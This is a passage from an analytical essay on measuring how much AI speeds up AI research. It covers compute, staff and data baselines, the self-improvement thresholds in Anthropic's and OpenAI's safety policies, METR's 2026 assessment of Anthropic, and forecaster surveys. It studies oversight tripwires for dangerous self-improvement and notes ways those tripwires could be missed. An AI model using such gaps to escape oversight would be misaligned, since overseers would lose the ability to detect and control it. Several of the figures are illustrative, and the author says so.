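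The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves out the shift towards research that needs less compute. Lifland, one of its forecasters, gives this as one reason to expect somewhat faster progress after full automation than the model predicts.

Forethought acknowledges that these workarounds have drawbacks. A company that avoids large experiments because it lacks chips may have to pass over more promising research. Past software progress also happened while computing power was growing quickly, so researchers could keep finding easy improvements at each new scale. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought lowered its estimate of how many times software would double for each doubling of total research effort from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

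Small experiments can also mislead researchers because some improvements, such as the transformer, help more in larger training runs. A laboratory that tested only small models could underestimate or drop such an idea, no matter how quickly its researchers worked.

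## Holding compute and staff fixed

In the example laboratory, AI makes researchers 2.24x as fast and algorithmic progress 1.56x as fast. The second figure assumes that, without AI, the laboratory would have the same staff and the same chips for experiments. Real companies keep hiring people and buying chips, partly with revenue from AI. Their AI agents also run on chips that could run experiments instead.

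Suppose the laboratory doubles its experiment compute in the year it starts using AI. In Greenblatt's formula, from the Redwood Research post, twice the compute makes algorithmic progress 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37x as fast. With AI as well, the pace is 1.56 × 1.37 ≈ 2.13x the old one, provided that new ideas are no harder to find than before. One can then ask three different questions about the laboratory:

| Question | What the present laboratory is compared with | Algorithmic progress |
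|---|---|---|
| How much does AI add with the same inputs? | The same staff and chips, without AI | 1.56x |
| How fast does the laboratory move with the inputs it has? | Its own earlier pace | 2.13x |
| How much does AI add, counting the chips it paid for? | A laboratory without AI that has only the chips it could then afford | 1.56x to 2.13x |

If the laboratory could have afforded 1.5 times as many chips as before without AI's help, its pace would have risen by a factor of 1.5^0.45 ≈ 1.20 anyway. The answer to the last question is therefore 2.13 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.77x.

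It is hard to tell how many of a company's chips were bought with money it earned because AI sped up its research. A company that used no AI in its research would still sell AI models, so only the extra money from having better models sooner should count. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop, in which faster research brings in money for more chips, in one of their models, and think it is obviously at work in individual companies already. They also note that AI companies get most of their money from investors rather than customers. Investors may pay for chips because they expect AI to speed up research, before it has done so.

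The answer also depends on the length of the period. AI cannot pay for many chips within the one week used in AI 2027's definition, but it might over three years.

As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration depends on both how fast the company is moving and whether AI is a plausible cause. On a natural reading, a company that doubled its pace only by spending AI revenue on chips would not meet it.

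### Staff

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier and Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration both hold staff numbers fixed, but a before-and-after ratio includes the effect of any hiring between the two dates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew 2–3x a year from 2023 to 2025.

In the example laboratory, doubling the staff multiplies speed by √2 ≈ 1.41, which makes algorithmic progress 1.41^0.55 ≈ 1.21x as fast. If the laboratory doubles both its staff and its chips, its pace with AI is 2.57x its old pace, but AI still accounts for a factor of only 1.56.

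The number of employees is a poor guide to how much research a company can do. Not all employees are researchers, and new hires take time to learn the job. If new hires are half as productive as their colleagues in the first year, doubling the staff makes progress only 1.12x as fast. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately.

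### Experiment compute

"The same inputs" could mean the chips the laboratory had before or the ones it has now. The choice makes no difference in Greenblatt's formula, where the effects of labour and compute multiply, but it matters if the two are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.44x as fast with the old chips and 1.65x as fast with twice as many, because the faster staff are then less limited by a shortage of chips. Doubling its chips would therefore raise the laboratory's multiplier even if its AI had not improved. AI 2027 avoids this by using a standard baseline.

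The assumption that ideas get no harder to find also becomes unrealistic over several years. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. If so, developers had to triple their effort every year to keep algorithmic efficiency growing at the same rate. A laboratory that started using AI but stopped adding staff and chips could, after a year, be progressing less than 1.56x as fast as before, even if AI still helped as much as it did at the start.

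The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the extreme case in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, apart from the progress already made. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete. The paper applies this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI models that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

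This model does not include labour, so AI agents cannot speed up research in it, however good they are. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model is accurate only while compute is the main constraint.

An appendix adds researchers' labour. The long-run pace then depends on how quickly labour and compute grow, rather than on how much of each the laboratory has. If AI's help counts as extra labour, a single jump to 2.24x would speed up algorithmic progress at first, but this effect would fade as the laboratory reached harder problems. With compute growing as fast as it has, half of the speedup would disappear within months. The laboratory would keep the extra progress it had already made, but the AI would have to keep improving to sustain the faster pace.

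### Training compute

Extra chips for experiments speed up research for as long as the developer has them, but doubling the size of the training run doubles effective compute only once. The pace of overall progress therefore depends on how fast training compute grows, and a developer that makes one unusually large jump may seem to have sped up permanently.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that Anthropic's model Mythos seemed to be ahead of the trend, but that it was a single data point and might have resulted from an increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

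AI 2027's definition allows almost no growth in training compute, while Greenblatt's overall multiplier allows it to grow equally fast with and without AI. In the example laboratory, effective compute doubles 4.11 times a year with AI and three times without, and one of those doublings comes from training compute in both cases. If training compute grew 4x a year instead of 2x, effective compute would double 5.11 times a year with AI and four times without. Overall progress would be 5.11 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.70x as fast as before the laboratory had AI and the larger budget, but AI's contribution would fall from 1.37x to 5.11 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.28x.

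### Data

Data is the hardest input to hold fixed, because the usual definition of algorithmic progress includes better data. If a lab pays doctors to write practice problems and its next model therefore needs less training compute, the reduction counts as algorithmic progress, even though the lab achieved it by spending more money.

Holding the data budget fixed would deal with this, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. The amount spent could change the multiplier considerably. If half of the example laboratory's algorithmic gains came from data that outside experts wrote at their own pace, AI would speed up only the other half, and the multiplier on algorithmic progress would fall from 1.56x to 1.28x.

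AI may also produce more of the data. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering the initial training text to give only a one-time gain, whereas AI could help design the tasks that models later practise on. A definition that held the amount of such data fixed would leave out some of AI's most useful work.

### The chips that run the agents

The laboratory's AI agents use computing power that a laboratory without agents could use for experiments. A gross multiplier, the kind used so far, ignores this, while a net multiplier assumes that the laboratory without AI has that computing power available for experiments.

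Suppose agents take 20% of the research compute and experiments get the other 80%. Without agents, the laboratory would have 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much compute for experiments, which would make algorithmic progress 1.25^0.45 ≈ 1.11x as fast. The gross multiplier of 1.56x therefore becomes a net multiplier of 1.56 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 1.41x. The multiplier on overall progress falls from 1.37x to 1.27x.

| Agents' share of research compute | Gain from giving it back | Net multiplier on algorithmic progress |
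|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02x | 1.52x |
| 20% | 1.11x | 1.41x |
| 40% | 1.26x | 1.24x |
| 63% | 1.56x | 1x |

The table assumes researchers are 2.24x as fast in every row. In practice, a laboratory would give its agents more chips only if it expected more help from them, so it should never get close to the last row.

AI 2027's multiplier appears to be net of the compute used to run the AIs, because the company has the same total compute with and without them. Subtracting that compute makes little difference there, since the superhuman coders use 5% of the total. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online post, describes a hypothetical fully automated company that uses 20% of its compute to run AI researchers.

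Greenblatt's definition of serial labour acceleration does not specify what happens to the agents' chips when the company gives up AI. If the company gets the chips back, its staff need a smaller speedup to leave it as well off as it was with AI. In the example laboratory, if agents were using 20% of the compute, a staff speedup of 1.86x would be enough, instead of 2.24x. Employees who answer a survey about AI's help probably do not think about the chips.

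The correction was probably negligible until recently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, its agents' use of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI noted that these figures do not measure research progress on their own.

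OpenAI did not publish the share, but it must have been 1% or less at the start because it grew 100-fold. If it rose from 0.2% to 20%, the correction grew from about 0.1% to 11%, whereas if it rose from 0.01% to 1%, the correction is still less than 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues knew of the 100-fold growth but still thought that research spending on running AI models was probably small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

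Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per person running them had also reached a record, but OpenAI noted that it had much more compute than in 2025, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

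Dollar figures cannot settle the matter, because a developer that runs agents gives up the research it would otherwise have done on those chips. A case at OpenAI suggests that researchers quickly find other uses for spare chips. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. Most of the chips therefore stayed in use, though the replacement work may have been less valuable. The chips also moved from one kind of training to another, rather than from agents to experiments.

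### Models that help to train other models

Developers also use AI models to write practice problems and to grade other models' answers during training. If a laboratory without AI help had to give up these uses too, the multiplier could be very large, however little AI helped the staff. Suppose the example laboratory gets two doublings a year from better algorithms without AI help, but one of them depends on models grading answers. If the comparison removes those models too, only one doubling is left, and the multiplier rises from 1.56x to 3.11x.

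A reader raised this problem with Greenblatt in an online discussion. The reader suspected that companies could not train reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, without using other models to produce data or check results. If so, even the fairly weak model that helped train the first reasoning models might have sped up progress more than doubling the staff's speed would have, which was clearly not what Greenblatt had in mind.

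He replied that he meant only AI's help with work that employees would otherwise or typically do. He did not want to exclude every use of models in training, since a company cannot train a model by trial and error without running it. He conceded that this made the definition less precise.

The loss of precision matters most when AI does the same kind of work as staff but far more of it. Suppose staff would have built 100 training environments (simulated tasks in which models practise) by hand, and agents build 10,000. The first 100 clearly count as AI help. The other 9,900 also count if "typically do" refers to the kind of work, but perhaps not if it refers to the amount.

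Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule about static roles is clearer here, because it depends on whether AI improves the method for building the environments, not on how many AI builds. But someone still has to decide when a change to that method counts as an improvement in the training process.

Another option discussed was to count only research engineering, which researchers could in principle measure with randomized trials. The reader saw the opposite danger here, that an AI that was mediocre at ordinary engineering but superb at mass-producing environments could set off extremely rapid progress while its measured acceleration stayed below 2x. One suggestion was to look for either a 2x acceleration of typical work or overall progress more than 1.5x as fast. This would catch both cases, but it tests for a milestone and does not produce a single multiplier.

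The choice also affects the net multiplier. If the laboratory without AI help still uses models for grading, that grading still takes up chips, and only the research agents' compute goes back to experiments.

### Gains that appear only at larger scale

A multiplier that holds at fixed compute may not hold when compute grows, because some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 1.5x a year in small runs and 2.5x in the largest.

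*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an attempt to separate the two kinds of gain. The team trained a small version of GPT-2 with several later improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Three that work at any scale together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. Another, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no training compute at this size, although many large models use it. Josephson estimates that the transformer cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs, and guesses that gains of this kind make up about 99% of the historical total.

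That 99% depends mostly on one invention, the transformer. The experiments used a single small model, measured only how well it predicted text, and left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come from. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer of the world's training runs are close in size to the largest. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal such gains. On that view, the laboratory needs its experiments to grow, even if it doesn't need constant access to the largest runs.

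Suppose algorithmic gains are useful to the example laboratory only as far as its training compute has grown by the same factor, the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The laboratory still discovers 3.11 doublings a year with AI and two without it, but it may not be able to use them all.

| Growth of training compute | Overall multiplier if gains work at any scale | Overall multiplier if gains need equal growth in training compute |
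|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 1.37x | 1x |
| 4x a year | 1.28x | 1x |
| 8x a year | 1.22x | 1.2x |

In the middle column, AI's help matters less when training compute grows faster, because larger training runs supply more of the progress. In the last column, it matters more, because the laboratory can use more of what AI helps it discover. At 8x a year, the laboratory without AI runs out of new algorithms before it runs out of chips. If training compute did not grow at all, the laboratory could not use any of its discoveries, with or without AI, and the multiplier would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

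The truth is probably between the two columns, and past data may not show where. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. With a fixed supply of chips, developers might have looked for different algorithms.

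## Choosing the world without AI

Fixing the staff and chips still leaves open which AI, if any, the imagined laboratory may use. Researchers and companies have used four baselines:

- no AI at all, as in Anthropic's staff survey about "zero AI assistance"
- only AI from before a certain year, as in AI 2027
- the previous model, as in METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6
- the developer's own past pace, as in some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules

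### Cut-off years

A later cut-off lowers the multiplier because it moves some of AI's help into the baseline. In the example laboratory, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.56x as fast as it would be with no AI. Suppose that older AI would have helped too, but less:

| AI allowed in the baseline | Speed of the baseline, compared with no AI | Multiplier from the latest AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 1.56x |
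| Up to 2022 | 1.02x | 1.53x |
| Up to 2024 | 1.10x | 1.42x |
| Up to the previous model | 1.40x | 1.11x |

AI 2027's forecasters used three different cut-offs for which AI the comparison world has. Their late-2024 survey asked about progress relative to a world without AI newer than 2022, while the figures on the scenario's website are relative to a world that also has AI from 2023. The definition Kokotajlo and Lifland published excludes only "post-2024 AIs". One of the forecasters called this confusing and thought they should perhaps have standardized the cut-off.

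The different cut-off years probably explain little of the gap between the survey's median of 1.15x and the website's 1.05x. If the cut-off alone explained the gap, the AI of 2023 would have sped up research by 1.15 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.10x, about two thirds of the whole effect, but the same forecaster did not think the AI of 2023 was particularly useful.

A reader asked why the forecasters had not used work without AI as their baseline, which would be cleaner than asking people to remember how good old models were. The forecaster replied that working without AI was longer ago, so it was harder to compare with, and that a recent baseline was more convenient for modeling. The reader worried that most visitors to the website would assume the numbers were relative to no AI and would underestimate how much AI was helping. The forecaster doubted that this confused many people. The choice of baseline mattered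 little in 2025, because the AI of 2023 and 2024 had not helped much, but it would matter a great deal if somebody moved the baseline to 2026.

The baseline year has to match the one assumed in the forecast that the multiplier is combined with. If a step in AI research would take four years with the tools of 2024, the latest AI in the table shortens it to 4 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 2.8 years. Dividing by 1.56 instead gives 2.6 years, which is too short because it counts the help from 2024's AI twice.

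### Comparing each model with the one before

When each model's multiplier is measured against the previous model, the total speedup is the product of the multipliers. If each of three successive models makes progress 1.2x as fast as the one before, the total is 1.2³ ≈ 1.73x, not the 1.6x that adding the gains would give. A company that compared each new model only with the last one could report 1.2x every time, even as its dependence on AI kept growing.

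METR's 1.8x speedup from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 can be converted in the same way to a speedup over working without AI. If people were 1.5x as fast at the test task with Opus 4.6 as without AI, they would be 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7x as fast with Fable 5.

This works because the task stays the same. It fails for the speedups on old and new tasks, since people change what they do each time the AI improves. Suppose the example laboratory gets a second model that makes coding 25x as fast as by hand, or 5x as fast as with the first model:

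| Measure | First model over no AI | Second model over first | Product | Second model over no AI, measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup on old tasks | 1.67x | 1.67x | 2.78x | 1.92x |
| Value uplift | 2.24x | 2.24x | 5x | 5x |
| Speedup on new tasks | 3x | 3x | 9x | 13x |

Only value uplift gives the same answer both ways. In the second comparison, the "old tasks" are the ones people chose with the first model, and they include five times as much code as the tasks people chose without AI. So if a company asks its staff after every release how much faster the new model makes their work, it can't safely multiply the answers.

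### Losing AI and never having had it

A laboratory that loses AI tomorrow is in a different position from one that never had it. Its researchers are used to delegating and may have forgotten, or never learned, how to do some of the work. Agents wrote much of its code, and perhaps no one has read all of it. It may also have hired people for their skill at directing agents rather than programming. In METR's second trial, which withheld AI only on individual tasks, one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

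On the other hand, the laboratory would keep what it had already built with AI, such as better tools for running experiments. A laboratory that never had AI would lack them.

Suppose the example laboratory's 1.56x compares it with a version of itself that has lost AI, has had time to adapt and has kept the tools built with AI. Suppose also that the laboratory would work at only 70% of the adapted version's pace for the first three months after losing AI, and that those tools make research 10% faster even when no AI is running.

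| The laboratory without AI | Multiplier on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Has just lost AI, over the first three months | 2.23x |
| Has just lost AI, over the first year | 1.69x |
| Lost AI and has adapted | 1.56x |
| Never had AI, and lacks the tools | 1.72x |

In the short run, losing AI is by far the worst of these. Over a year it is about as bad as never having had AI, because the laboratory recovers and its tools are still useful. The 70% and 10% figures are invented, and I know of no reason to expect the real effects to be similar in size. But the choice of world clearly matters when the multiplier is defined in weeks.

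In Kokotajlo and Lifland's imagined company, any new researchers get time to adapt, but the definition does not specify whether the existing staff do. They define the multiplier as the number of weeks without AI that would equal one week with it, so a reader could easily imagine a company whose AI has just stopped working.

Respondents can also interpret survey questions differently. Anthropic's staff, asked about their uplift relative to "zero AI assistance", probably pictured suddenly losing Claude in their present jobs. Greenblatt's question about doing last week's work again without AI suggests a sudden loss even more strongly. METR's question about how many months it would take to deliver last month's value leaves some time to adapt, but does not mention adapting. Its question about hiring copies of the respondent is harder to interpret, because copies with the same skills would also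 have the same habits.

The AI 2027 survey used a 2022 cut-off, which encouraged respondents to recall how they worked two years earlier. This avoids the problem of a sudden loss of AI, but respondents may compare the company's current pace with its past one and so include the effects of new chips and colleagues.

A clearer question would state both the cut-off and the time to adapt, such as "If, a year ago, your company had given up all AI released after 2022 and had since adjusted as well as it could, how fast would it be progressing compared with now?" People would still have to guess, but they would all be estimating the same quantity.

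### Present pace and past pace

A before-and-after ratio avoids the guessing, since both rates are on record. It is related to the progress multiplier as follows:

progress multiplier = before-and-after ratio ÷ (present pace without AI ÷ earlier pace)

The before-and-after ratio equals the multiplier only if the developer's pace without AI would have stayed the same. Suppose a developer's pace rises from 1.0 to 1.5, a before-and-after ratio of 1.5x. If harder problems would have slowed its pace to 0.75 without AI, the multiplier is 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2x. If new staff and chips would have raised its pace to 1.25 even without AI, the multiplier is 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2x.

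AI may also only sustain the existing pace. If a developer stays at a pace of 1.0 but would have slowed to 0.5 without AI, an observer would find no acceleration in its records, even though it is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This could happen if the developer can no longer increase its spending on chips as quickly as before, just as its AI becomes good enough to make up for it.

Keeping up a faster pace takes more and more research effort, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra points out that the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply the extra effort.

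The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, shows how large the difference can become. To double the pace, efficiency has to grow 9x a year, and effort has to grow 9x a year to keep up. If people and chips still supply only a 3x increase, the contribution from AI has to triple every year:

| Time since the pace doubled | Before-and-after ratio | Factor by which AI must raise research effort | Pace if the laboratory lost AI |
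|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2x | 2x | 1x the old pace |
| 1 year | 2x | 6x | 0.33x |
| 2 years | 2x | 18x | 0.11x |

The third column is also the multiplier on algorithmic progress under AI 2027's definition, which starts both versions of the company from the same point. After a year, a laboratory advancing at twice its old pace would have a multiplier of 6, because if it lost AI then, it would advance at only a third of its old pace. Even perfectly adapted staff would be that slow, because the problems would be much harder by then. A laboratory that had never used AI would still be working on easier problems at the old pace, so the laboratory with AI would be only 2x as fast as that one on the same date.

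### Anthropic's changing threshold

Anthropic has used both kinds of comparison in its safety rules. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold for dramatic acceleration was a before-and-after ratio. Anthropic would meet it if it observed or projected the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

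Anthropic estimated the average growth by multiplying 4.2x a year from training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after the first stage of training. This comes to about 35x a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000x in one year. The 3x was an informal estimate, and if it had been 2x, the threshold would have been about 550x.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the number. A model would meet the new threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged in April that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, though it meant the rate. Under Greenblatt's formula, making researchers twice as fast speeds up overall progress by only about 1.3x, so the threshold would have been much easier to meet under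 the productivity reading.

In April, Anthropic also replaced the historical period with a counterfactual, so progress now had to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant contributions from AI. Anthropic's announcement described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, while the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes". The revision did change which companies would qualify, since a laboratory whose pace had stayed constant only because of AI could now meet the speed requirement.

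The July 8, 2026 version rules out that possibility. Anthropic now requires a pace double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff, computing power or general productivity, accounts for much of the doubling. Finally, continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

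The following table applies the tests of speed to five laboratories that all started at a pace of 1.0, which is assumed to be both their average and their fastest earlier pace.

| Pace now | Pace now without AI | Before-and-after ratio | Multiplier | Past pace only (2025) | Counterfactual only (April 2026) | Both (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1x | 2x | no | yes | no |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5x | 2x | no | yes | no |
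| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5x | 1.2x | no | no | no |
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 2x | 1.6x | yes | no | no |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 2x | 2.5x | yes | yes | yes |

Cotra's summary of the July threshold mentions only the past pace. This makes no difference if the company would have kept its old pace or slowed down without AI. It matters in the fourth row, where new staff and chips would have sped up the company even without AI, so it would need a pace of 2.5 to qualify.

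Anthropic explained that if AI were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that a company could come to rely on AI for most of its progress without reaching the threshold. The same policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that are heavily relied on and could carry out sabotage, which covers some of the danger and does not depend on the pace of progress.

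The July text leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion because it doesn't specify a measure of aggregate capabilities or a date when AI's contributions became significant. If progress in 2025 was unusually fast and Anthropic counts that year as a time before AI contributed much, the threshold rises. For example, if the fastest earlier pace was 1.2 rather than 1.0, a laboratory would have to reach 2.4.

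The policy does specify that doubling the rate means squaring a normal year's growth, so in its example 9x becomes about 81x. Anthropic would also meet the broader threshold, without comparing speeds, if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI that improves itself, both relative to 2024. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the researchers' "2024 baseline". OpenAI must then have strong security controls.

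It is unclear whether that baseline includes the AI tools that researchers already used in 2024. OpenAI is more explicit about its baseline for chemical and biological weapons, where it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021.

Giving everyone an assistant is a parallel speedup. If it helped as much as doubling the research staff, the example laboratory's algorithmic progress would be about 1.2x as fast. A company could therefore reach High long before its overall progress doubled.

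The higher threshold, Critical, covers fully automated AI research. A model meets it by being a superhuman AI research scientist or by speeding up progress enough. The second criterion requires the model to cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

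This is a before-and-after ratio of 5x, compared with Anthropic's 2x. If other inputs grow as they used to, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers would have to become about 34x as fast to produce a fivefold speedup, compared with 5.3x for a doubling. The 34x figure is slightly beyond the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula. But OpenAI has far more computing power than it had in 2024, so part of a fivefold speedup could come from chips. The requirement that the model "causes" the improvement seems to exclude that part, but the framework does not explain how to separate the model's contribution from that of the chips.

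The online post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases or specify how many months "several" is. The post proposes halting development when an independent body judges that models have reached a two-month time horizon. Using a fixed level of ability would avoid the need to choose a baseline. But a company would eventually reach that level at any pace, so reaching it would not show whether progress was accelerating.

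OpenAI may change these rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

### A forecast of threefold acceleration

Even a carefully written definition based on the past pace of progress can confuse people. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The main question was whether progress would become three times as fast.

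The formal definition required a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Progress that used to take a year would then take four months. If effective compute used to grow 35x a year, as Anthropic estimates, it would have to grow about 43,000x a year for two years.

Under this definition, forecasters had to estimate how much more compute an old model's algorithms would have needed to match a new model, if a team had about three months to adjust them to the larger scale. An imaginary panel of experts would decide when two models were equally good, based on their economic value. This method counts improvements that tests of text prediction miss, such as training models to reason, but it relies heavily on the panel's judgement.

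METR's introduction to the results describes the threefold increase differently, as the progress of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. The two descriptions are equivalent only if progress in those three years was as fast as the 2018–2024 average. If it was 1.5x as fast, tripling it would mean 4.5x the 2018–2024 average.

The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. On the assumption that AI did better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. But the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

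METR tried to define the concepts, but the participants' explanations suggested that they had still interpreted them differently. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, while the superforecasters were split. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration.

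Different interpretations probably explain only part of that disagreement, since the superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events. The medians are fragile anyway, because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

The formal question did not require AI to cause the acceleration either. Acceleration from a sudden, large increase in the supply of chips would have counted, although both groups thought that unlikely and considered improvements after the first stage of training the most likely to speed up. If the question had asked about a progress multiplier of 3 instead, forecasters would also have had to estimate how fast the field would move without AI. Someone who expected progress to slow sharply without AI could reasonably have given a multiplier of 3 a much higher probability.

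## Estimating the multiplier from observed progress: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It contains two things a progress multiplier depends on: an estimate of a before-and-after ratio, taken from the company's internal records, and a guess at how much of the change AI had caused.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

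The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR worked from scores, internal training data and interviews.

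METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, as well as estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence for a multiplier on algorithms.

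Bot Mutiny reports other limits on the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

### How fast Anthropic's scores rose

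The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models the company never released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9x as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x). They now rise about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

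Recent internal models raised Anthropic's previous estimate of about 1.7x to 1.9x. They also made it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from public models alone.

Other reasonable analyses of the data give multipliers from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4x. It offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would favour 1.4x, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would favour 1.9x.

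The estimate also depends on the shape of the trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's chart with a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope, and found that a slope of 1.63x fitted the data quite well. If the baseline is 15 points a year, 1.63x is about 24 points. A jump of 5 points would raise the first year's gain to 29, but the next year's gain would be 24. The slope is 1.69x if the faster trend starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, which leaves time for the model to affect research. The commenter suspected that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

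Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2x as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. It said the figure might be too high, for example because progress had been unusually slow for a period before October 2025. The benchmarks were also becoming saturated, and improvement is harder to measure when a model already passes nearly every test.

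### Whether AI caused the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a rival explanation. Frontier ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. Almost all of this acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), arriving a year later.

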